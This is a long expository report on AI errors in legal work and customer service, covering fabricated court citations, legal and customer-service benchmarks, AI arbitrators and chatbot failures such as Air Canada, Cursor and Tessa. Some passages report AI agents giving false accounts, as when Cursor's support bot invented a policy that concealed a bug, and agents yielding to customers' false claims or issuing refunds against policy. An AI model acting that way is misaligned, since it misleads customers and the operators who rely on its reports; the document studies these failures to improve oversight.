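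*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Taiwan that randomly assigned 39 doctors, with nearly 16,000 patients between them, to work with or without alerts from an AI system that read electrical recordings of the heart. The system alerted the doctor when it classified a patient as at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with alerts had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The overall reduction was only just statistically significant, but it was larger among the patients the system had identified as high-risk, whose risk of death fell by about 31%.

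## Legal work: invented citations, research tools and automated decisions

Lawyers support their arguments with earlier court decisions, and language models sometimes invent those decisions. An invented case looks like good work because it has a plausible name, court and date, and often a quotation that suits the argument perfectly. Unusually for such a grave error, it is also quick to check. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two that the case doesn't exist, while a wrong diagnosis can take weeks to uncover.

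An invented citation wastes a few minutes in a research memo that somebody checks, but in a court filing it can lose the client the case. In 2023, a court in Maine dismissed a complaint that relied on two fabricated cases and made the person who brought it pay legal costs, according to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. Lawyers can also lose money, clients and their licence. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute because three filings contained fictitious citations. In Ontario, a lawyer had to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Colorado suspended a lawyer's licence in 2023 for a similar filing.

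Models can also invent facts. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony, which a lawyer used in an appeal against a murder conviction, and that New Mexico's highest court fined the lawyer. Checking testimony takes longer than checking a citation because someone has to search the trial record.

### Why the number of cases is not an error rate

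Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. To include one, he requires the court or tribunal to have found or implied that somebody relied on invented material, though he makes some exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. An opponent's accusation isn't normally enough. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

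The database leaves out invented citations that nobody caught and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares an earlier count of about 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million cases filed in the US since January 2023, or about one in 41,000. But most of those cases probably involved no AI. If AI helped to write filings in a tenth of them, the rate among those cases would be one in 4,100. If courts also caught and mentioned only a tenth of the cases with invented material, it would be one in 410. Both tenths are guesses, so the true rate could easily be a hundred times the first figure.

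Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, and the number has fallen during 2026. He logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, though the latest figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions. The trend also isn't the same everywhere. National Magazine counted 80 Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations in 2025, and 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026.

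The errors may also be getting harder to spot. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), a federal appeals court said in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and false statements of law. Someone has to read the cited case to find these, so a smaller share of them will reach the database.

### Who noticed the errors, and when

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm that advises OpenAI on deploying AI safely, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026. The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed earlier decisions and cited a case that didn't exist, according to Legal Cheek (2026). Futurium's *Sullivan & Cromwell, 42 Citations, and the Layer Governance Can't Reach* counts 42 errors in the list the firm later sent the judge.

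Whoever drafted the motion could have caught the invented case by looking it up. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review then missed the errors too. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, caught them. According to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency Please Don't Sanction Us for All These* (2026), the partner responsible learned of them a week after the filing and apologised to the judge two days later. Lawyers file emergency motions to get quick rulings, so the court could have ruled before anybody noticed the errors.

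Errors in a judge's ruling can do more harm, because the ruling binds the parties and other lawyers can cite it. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had drafted with AI. The rulings misquoted state law, mentioned people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. In Mississippi, a clerk to Judge Henry Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the case file for an early draft. The court published that draft before the usual review, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

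In New Jersey, an intern working for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for a ruling in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Neals wrote in a letter, quoted by FedScoop, that the intern had no authorisation and told nobody. The ruling, which went against CorMedix, came out on 30 June 2025. Its errors stood for about three weeks, until the company's lawyers pointed them out. The lawyers wrote to the judge on 22 July and the court issued an order the next day, according to the footnotes of a letter from Senator Grassley.

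Noticing an error doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. In a Delaware case in January 2026, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a new version the next day. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the new version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

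People can also skip a check because they think the software has done it. Lawyers for the insurer State Farm cited seven invented cases across eight filings. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer who had used the AI tool wrongly believed that it was connected to the firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and that it checked its own citations.

Asking the same model to confirm its work is no substitute for checking it independently. In Mata v. Avianca, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions they had cited after the judge and the opposing side questioned the citations, but ChatGPT had invented the copies too. Even a database search can mislead, because courts repeat invented citations when they condemn them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how Westlaw and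 its competitor Lexis now mark such citations.

An opponent is a good reviewer because finding an error helps them win. That check is missing when the opponent has no lawyer or doesn't contest the case, and when the work never goes to court. An error in a will, for example, may go unnoticed until after the client has died. The court cases also can't show what share of errors opponents catch, since the ones they miss rarely become public.

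### Testing research tools and citation checkers

Specialised research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the tool searches a legal database and the model writes its answer from the results. In 2023 LexisNexis promised that its legal citations would be "hallucination-free". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested several leading tools in 2024 and found wrong or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* explains that errors can enter both when the tool searches for documents and when the model writes from them.

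Those figures include answers that cite a real case for a claim it doesn't support, so the share of invented cases was lower. The tools have changed since 2024, so the study is now more useful as a warning about vendors' claims than as an estimate of today's error rates.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) summarises a newer study in which Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson planted citation errors in legal briefs to test whether AI could catch them. The detector that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but were much worse at finding wrong page references and misrepresented content.

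A law firm could therefore prevent most invented citations at little cost by automatically looking up every case before filing. A lawyer would still have to read the decisions that matter most to the argument. Omissions are even harder to catch, because nothing in a brief shows that a binding decision is missing. Williams argues that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the work. That seems slightly too strong, since a second search with a different tool would find some missing cases with much less effort.

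There is little evidence on how people compare with AI. In a study by Salinas and colleagues, which Williams also describes, law professors compared AI answers on contract law with those of other professors and generally preferred the AI's. But they judged which answer was better for students, which isn't the same as checking for dangerous mistakes.

### No credit for work with a material hallucination

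Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, has built a benchmark that comes closer to real legal work. *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (LawNext, 2026) describes one task in which an agent reviews the contracts of a software company that a buyer wants to acquire for $458 million, then writes a memo on the risks. To pass, the agent must meet all 57 grading criteria, which cover nine legal issues hidden in the documents. This strict standard makes sense when one missed clause can ruin a deal.

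Artificial Analysis tests models on 120 of Harvey's unpublished tasks. At the launch in July 2026, the best of 28 models passed 14.2% of them and 13 models passed none, according to the firm's *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). The firm has since added a second rule, described in its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. Graders check each finished document against the task's source files for invented content. A single "material" hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the task's score to zero. Minor hallucinations don't affect the score.

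| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 meets more of the criteria than any other model on the published list but ranks only tenth. A law firm that chose a model by the share of criteria met would pick one that produces more than 50 times as many material hallucinations as the top-ranked model.

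Most of the gap between the first and last columns comes from requiring systems to meet every criterion. If a system met each of 57 criteria with an independent probability of 94.4%, it would pass less than 4% of such tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is first in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which applies Harvey's all-or-nothing rule but apparently no separate hallucination check. It meets 96.3% of the criteria but passes 27.1% of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra is twelfth there and second on the Artificial Analysis list. The hallucination check may explain part of that difference, but the two firms also use different software and graders.

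The all-or-nothing rule treats every missed criterion alike, so a low score doesn't mean that most of the work is dangerous. The hallucination rule separates errors by severity, so its results are more useful for deciding whether AI can replace people. Even the leader averages 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about four in 120 tasks and 300 in 10,000. The system in the running example makes 10 grave errors in 10,000 cases, though not every material hallucination would be grave. The leader costs about $7 a task, so a firm would spend most of its money on the lawyer who checks the result.

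Neither leaderboard includes human lawyers, who might also fail many of the tasks under such a strict rule. The published scores don't show whether a system expressed doubt about the passages it invented.

### Failure rates for each task

Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, studied the rules and guidelines on AI that apply to the state's lawyers, judges and litigants. These tell lawyers to understand a tool's limitations and to check its output in proportion to the task. Williams argues that nobody can do this properly without knowing how often a tool fails at that task, how badly, and how likely somebody is to catch the failure. Existing studies mostly cover only how often tools fail. Without the other information, courts and professional bodies rely on training, checklists and mandatory review. A lawyer at a Mississippi firm filed invented citations even though the firm's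 written policy required lawyers to verify AI output.

The paper calls for failure rates for each task and comparisons with current practice. Artificial Analysis breaks its results down by area of law, but uses only five tasks in each. A system that passed all five could still have a true failure rate of up to 45% in that area, at the 95% confidence level.

Williams also wants tests of how readily a tool accepts a false premise. An employer could ask 100 questions that assume something untrue, such as who wrote the dissent in a unanimous decision, and count how often the tool accepts the premise. The test should also include questions with true premises, to measure how often the tool wrongly rejects them. Lawyers often start their research with a conclusion in mind, and a tool that accepts false premises will tend to support that conclusion.

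The paper also calls for measuring miscalibration. For legal work, an employer should calculate it separately for each kind of claim, because a system could be justifiably confident that a case exists but overconfident about what the judge decided.

Williams doubts that ordinary statistics can measure the reliability of AI-written documents, since each document is unique. A firm can't use a failure rate to determine whether a particular brief is sound, but it can grade a random sample of its briefs to estimate how many contain a grave error, much as researchers have done with AI-written medical notes.

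### An AI law firm and an AI arbitrator

Some organisations already use AI for more than legal research. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that provides its services through AI. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court by writing letters, preparing documents and guiding the client up to trial. The regulator said the system would not propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it, and would need the client's approval for each step. Named solicitors remain accountable. The founders planned to check everything the system wrote at first, and later only a sample.

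These limits reduce the risk without requiring the system to notice its own errors. A system that doesn't propose case law has little opportunity to invent any, and the cap on the debt limits what a client can lose. The client's approval is a weaker check, since a shopkeeper may not know that a claim names the wrong company or comes too late. The regulator's announcement didn't give an error rate for the system or for solicitors doing the same work. But without the system, many small businesses would give up on the debt, because a solicitor could cost more than they are owed. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get inadequate help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems.

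The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. At launch it handled only two-party construction disputes that didn't need a hearing, and both parties had to agree to use it. The system summarises each side's case and lets the parties correct the summary. It then drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing.

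Letting the parties correct the summary is an easy way to catch misunderstood facts before they affect the outcome. Their corrections can't prevent bad reasoning later on, which leaves the human arbitrator as the main safeguard against it. Automation bias could weaken the arbitrator's review, so the association could have arbitrators decide a random sample of cases before they see the draft. Careful review matters more in arbitration than in court, because American courts generally won't overturn an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong.

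### Judging the accuracy of a robot judge

Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, proposes three ways someone could show that an AI judge was more accurate than a human one. One is consensus, as in baseball, where human umpires get about 8% of their ball and strike calls wrong and even critics of robot umpires accept that the machines are more accurate. But baseball has a written definition of a strike and radar to measure the pitch, and even there, human umpires often depart from the literal rule in ways that players and fans expect, so the comparison depends partly on what counts as correct.

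Another way is to compare the consequences of decisions. Hasday cites a study of bail in New York City by Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants as the judges did, or jail 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The study is closer to a severity test than most because it measures the harm that decisions cause. However, nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Hasday argues that such comparisons are difficult even for bail.

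For wider use, Hasday suggests testing how often an AI judge agrees with appeal courts. If it agreed with them more often than the original judges did, that would be evidence of greater accuracy. Like average accuracy, this measure treats all disagreements as equally serious. It also leaves out cases that nobody appealed, many of which were easy. The test would therefore miss any absurd mistakes an AI judge might make in easy cases that human judges always get right. It would be better to add a random sample of ordinary cases and grade the errors by harm.

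Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of judges is more accurate than a single judge if they decide independently and each is more likely right than wrong. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of five 83.7%. An AI that reproduced what most qualified judges would decide could therefore be more accurate than the average judge. But the gain shrinks if judges tend to make the same mistakes, and following the majority makes the result worse in any kind of case that most judges get wrong.

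### Whether appeal can replace self-detection

Appeals correct some AI errors. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes a Georgia case in which a trial judge sided with a party who had apparently relied on invented cases, and an appeal court cancelled the order. But the right to appeal is unlikely to make up for an AI system's inability to notice its own mistakes, because people can appeal against human judges too.

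Suppose the two candidates in the running example are judges. The person fails to notice 2 of their own grave errors, and the system notices none of its 10. If appeals corrected half of these errors for each judge, the person would leave 1 and the system 5. The system would do five times as much serious harm whatever share the appeals corrected, unless people challenged its errors more often or more successfully than a human judge's.

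A court could create that difference by giving everybody who loses before an AI judge a free and simple review by a person. The reviews would have to correct 9 of the system's 10 grave errors to leave 1, the same number that remains after appeals from the human judge. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, 9 in 10 of the people harmed would have to ask for a review. Many wouldn't, because they wouldn't realise the decision was wrong, couldn't face more proceedings, or would assume the machine must be right.

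Reviews can also come too late. A tenant who wins an appeal six months after an eviction has already lost their home, whereas a company that recovers money it was wrongly ordered to pay may lose little more than interest. A court that wanted to rely on appeals could limit the AI judge to disputes over money, or delay its decisions until the deadline for appeals had passed.

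## Customer service: refunds, false policies and people in distress

Most customer-service errors are easy to undo. A shop that refunds the wrong amount can pay the difference, and a customer given the wrong delivery date finds out when the parcel doesn't come. Average accuracy is therefore a fairer test here than in medicine or law, and companies have gone further in replacing staff. But some people who contact a company or charity have lost a relative, had a card stolen or stopped eating, and a mistake with them can do much more harm.

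### How far companies have replaced staff

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported in October 2026 that the world's call centres employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Employment had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after 62 quarterly readings without a fall. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT launched. Since then they have stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing, so a general slowdown is unlikely to be the explanation there. Half of the call-centre workers in those countries who change jobs move to other service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

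A fall of 5.3% is small given how much companies could save. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, a forum essay, says a call costs $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with AI. It attributes the slow pace to technology that wasn't ready and customers' preference for people. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reported that overseas call-centre employment was still growing quickly in August. That is hard to reconcile with Revelio's global figures, unless the two cover different employers or countries.

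### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant it had built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats, or 2.3 million conversations, in its first month. According to Klarna, customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and the time to resolve a problem fell from 11 minutes to under 2. These figures are averages or totals, which would not reveal a few serious errors. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that giving too much weight to cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

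Klarna's announcement gave 700 as an estimate of how many full-time agents could have done its assistant's work, not as a count of dismissals. The headline of *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026) nevertheless says that Klarna dismissed 700 workers before finding that it needed experts for complicated cases. Klarna kept the assistant, which it said was doing the work of 853 agents by late 2025. The assistant has therefore lasted for routine questions, with people available for the rest, but Klarna's figures don't separate small errors from serious ones.

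Klarna now plans to let AI do more, and has opened a waiting list for an assistant that handles returns, books restaurants and buys products for customers (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). A mistaken purchase is harder to undo than a wrong answer, but customers pay only when the product arrives, which gives them time to notice the mistake.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The staff's union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not considered all the relevant factors, and dropped the cuts. CFi.CN's *AI到底行不行* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg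 column, also reports that calls surged after the rollout. A short-lived fall in calls is weak evidence that the work has gone, since customers whose problems the bot didn't solve may call again later.

The bank has since expanded its use of AI. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) describes a platform that handles more than two million voice and message conversations a month and that the bank says resolves more enquiries from start to finish. *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task* (Neely, 2026) reports that the bank has also divided every role into tasks, as part of a workforce plan costing roughly $90 million over three years. Neely argues that AI automates tasks rather than whole roles, which fits the argument for giving AI only the work where a grave error can't arise. The bank's latest job cuts affect technology staff (*Commonwealth Bank tech staff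 hit by fresh job cuts*, Information Age, 2026).

L'Oréal has used AI partly to help its human advisers. *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that advisers used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code, and now type a request. Shoppers at two of L'Oréal's brands can also track orders and get answers from AI directly. The 64% figure measures handling time saved, not whether errors rose or fell, but a wrong discount code costs little and the adviser or the customer will probably notice it.

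### When the average is a fair test

In the running example, a system that notices none of its grave errors does less harm than the person if a grave error is no worse than about 26 minor ones. If a minor error costs $20, the limit for a grave one is about $500. A company whose worst likely mistake costs less than this could choose between the system and the person by average accuracy and seldom choose wrongly. Mistakes in handling many refunds, bookings and delivery questions cost less than that.

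This assumes that mistakes are discovered, but customers report them selectively. A customer will probably complain about getting $50 too little but may not mention getting $50 too much. A count of complaints could therefore miss many of the errors that cost the company money.

It also assumes that errors happen independently, but a bot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. An error that costs $100 per customer costs $1 million if 10,000 customers rely on it before anybody notices.

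### Invented rules and harmful advice

In four well-known cases, chatbots gave advice that was worse than a wrong delivery date.

| Chatbot | Its error | Any sign of doubt | Who found the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada (2022) | Customers could claim a bereavement fare after travelling | None, though it linked to the correct rule | Airline employees, after the customer had paid |
| Cursor (2025) | A subscription was valid on only one device | None | Customers, who complained online |
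| New York City (2024) | Employers could take workers' tips, and landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers | Only a general warning that answers might be wrong | Journalists |
| Tessa (2023) | People with eating disorders could safely cut calories to lose weight | None; it described the diet as safe | An activist who tried it |

Outsiders or staff found all four errors, and the chatbots flagged none of them. Chatbots may sometimes notice their own errors, but the news doesn't cover cases where a bot stops in time.

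When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt needed a flight, Air Canada's chatbot answered that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, as DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* explains. A simple program that compared each answer with the page it cited could have caught the error. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the two fares, plus interest and fees. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. This matters little for liability, because a company must take care that its information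 is accurate, whatever produces it.

The damages came to about US$480, close to the $500 threshold for a grave error. The legal rule behind them exposes the company to larger losses, because every customer who relied on the same answer could have made the same claim.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had a bug that logged some users out when they switched devices. An AI support agent that signed its emails "Sam" told customers this was a new policy, but no such policy existed. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions before a co-founder apologised and corrected the answer. The company could undo the false statement with a post and a refund, but the agent had also hidden the bug by giving customers a plausible reason for the logouts. A person who didn't know why users were being logged out would probably have asked a colleague.

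New York's chatbot did a different kind of damage, because the people at risk weren't the ones using it. A café owner who followed its advice on tips would have taken money from staff who never saw the conversation. Ten journalists asked the chatbot the same question and all got wrong answers, according to Rabanser and colleagues, who think tests of calibration and consistency would have given the city an early warning. Having a city lawyer check the chatbot's answers to the hundred most common questions would have been more direct. The chatbot stayed online after the journalists' report, and in January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

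Tessa is the most serious of the four. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, decided to close a helpline that nearly 70,000 people had contacted in the previous year, and to offer Tessa, a chatbot, alongside its other resources. Researchers had tested Tessa as a program with fixed answers, but Cass, the company that ran it, later added generative AI. The activist Sharon Maxwell then published answers from Tessa that recommended a daily calorie deficit and regular weighing, and NEDA took the chatbot offline.

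The charity said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that it had not seen such answers before. Even if a check of all those conversations had found nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 830, by the rule of three. At that rate, more than 80 out of 70,000 people a year could receive harmful advice. They are also unlikely to report it, since someone with an eating disorder may welcome permission to eat less. The error could even raise the average satisfaction score.

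### How τ-bench simulates refunds and bookings

Companies can look for some of these errors before deployment by using simulated customers. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains two such tests, one with 115 tasks for an online shop and one with 50 tasks for an airline. The Princeton team later used the airline test. Yao and colleagues worked at Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents.

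A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or reservations. In one shop task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same order, but the shop's rules allow only the return or the exchange. The customer wants to know how much each would save, and then to choose the one that saves more. To pass, the agent must refund the bottle to the right card, change nothing else, and state both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The instructions also describe the customer as "in debt and sad today", but the agent's response to that doesn't affect the score.

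Grading by the final database is fast and objective because each task has only one correct outcome, but it can hide mistakes. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could pass even if it broke the shop's policy by issuing a refund without the customer's confirmation. The agent can also transfer the customer to a person, but this doesn't change the database, so the score can't distinguish a sensible handover from a flat refusal.

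Rabanser and colleagues checked the airline conversations, not only the final result, for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to talk their way around the rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model, and remained so in Princeton University's later summary of the results. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exact arithmetic in transactions.

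The design of the airline test suggests another reason. An agent can get a charge wrong in many ways, because the right amount can depend on the customer's membership level, the cabin, the number of bags and the mix of payment methods. The software rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but it doesn't check how many bags the agent charges for. An airline could prevent that error by having ordinary software calculate the baggage fee, even if the agent never learns to notice its mistakes.

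Most of the violations were of low or moderate severity. On the Princeton scale, a high-severity violation counts as four times as bad as a low-severity one, while in NOHARM severe harm counts as 24 times as bad as mild harm. A ratio of four may be reasonable for bookings, but it would be too low for a helpline.

Faulty answer keys can also make a careful agent look bad. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that some of the 24 airline tasks it left out required agents to cancel flights against policy. An agent that correctly refused would have failed the task, and if it was confident in its refusal, it would also have looked overconfident.

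### A harder test at a simulated bank

The newest version of the test, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is set in a bank with 698 documents about its products and rules. Its 97 tasks require about 19 documents and 10 actions on average, and the agent has to find some of its tools by reading the documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the rules and the card's recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead.

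In March 2026 the best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks, and no agent completed more than 13.4% of them in all four attempts. When the researchers supplied the right documents, the best result was 39.7%, so applying the rules was much of the difficulty. Scores have since roughly doubled. On Artificial Analysis's *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%.

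A failure rate of nearly half may be less disastrous than it sounds, because the tasks are deliberately hard and the score counts all failures equally. Shi and colleagues sorted the earlier models' failures by cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfounded assumptions and poor searching | About 23% | Recommending credit cards to a customer who asked about the best referral bonus on any account |
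| Products that affect one another | About 14.5% | Choosing a savings account with a bonus over one that pays more without it |
| Doing things in the wrong order | About 5% | Requesting a higher credit limit while a dispute is open, which leads to automatic rejection |
| Trusting the customer's word | About 4% | Paying out on disputes that the bank is still reviewing |

The rarest of the four errors, trusting the customer, is the most dangerous. Many agents had just seen in the bank's records that a dispute was under review, but credited the money without checking again when the customer claimed that the bank had approved it. A fraudster could repeat that claim in thousands of chats. If trusting customers still caused 4% of failures, the leading model would make this error in about 2% of tasks. The current models may have a different mix of failures, and the real rate is probably much lower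 because ordinary customers rarely lie about disputes.

The test provides little evidence about invented policies, because only two of its 97 tasks check whether an agent makes something up when the documents don't contain the answer. That failure is close to what happened at Cursor. To measure it, a company could write a few hundred questions about policies it doesn't have and count how often its bot describes one as if it existed.

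*Bank-World* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests for another error that a simple check would miss. An agent can leave the total balance correct while paying the wrong recipients or skipping a required approval. For example, if it owes two customers $50 each and sends $100 to one of them, the total is correct but the other customer gets nothing.

### Why targets for closed cases reward missed escalation

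Companies often judge a bot by the share of cases it closes without a person. Klarna's assistant handled two-thirds of chats in its first month, but that figure doesn't show how many of those chats should have gone to a person, or how many of the rest the assistant could have handled.

The definition of a resolved case makes this worse. In 2025 the software company Intercom charged 99 cents for each case its AI agent resolved, and it counted a case as resolved if the customer confirmed it or left without asking for more help. Customers who leave may have their answer, or they may have given up, believed a false policy or become too distressed to go on. A supplier paid per resolved case gains nothing from handing distressed customers over to a person.

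In the running example, a target for the share of cases closed can favor the wrong system. A system that hands over 105 of its 10,000 cases, including 8 of its 10 grave errors, closes 98.95% of them and misses a 99% target. A system that never hands anything over closes 100% and meets the target, but lets all 10 grave errors through. A manager could bring the first system up to the target by making it slightly less cautious, and the reports would show only an improvement.

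The study of AI phone agents found that rewarding caution alone doesn't work either, so a company needs to measure missed handovers and needless ones separately. People can read a random sample of closed chats and judge which ones needed a person. The company should also count customers who come back within a week through any channel, because someone who abandons a chat and then phones would otherwise count as one success for the bot and one new call for the staff.

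Severe distress is too rare for a small sample of contacts to capture, so testers could pose as customers who have had a card stolen or who mention suicide. If the bot hands all of 100 such contacts to a person, then by the rule of three it probably misses fewer than about 3% of contacts of that kind. For the most dangerous subjects, a fixed rule that always offers a person would be safer than relying on the bot to detect its uncertainty. Commonwealth Bank uses an AI agent to connect customers with the right support and is extending it beyond its retail bank, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. Such an agent needs the same tests, since sending a customer with a stolen card to the wrong queue is also a missed escalation.

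Escalation also requires someone to take the case. Commonwealth Bank could reverse its cuts because it still had its staff. NEDA took its chatbot, Tessa, offline just as its helpline was closing, so people who wanted to talk to the charity about an eating disorder lost both.
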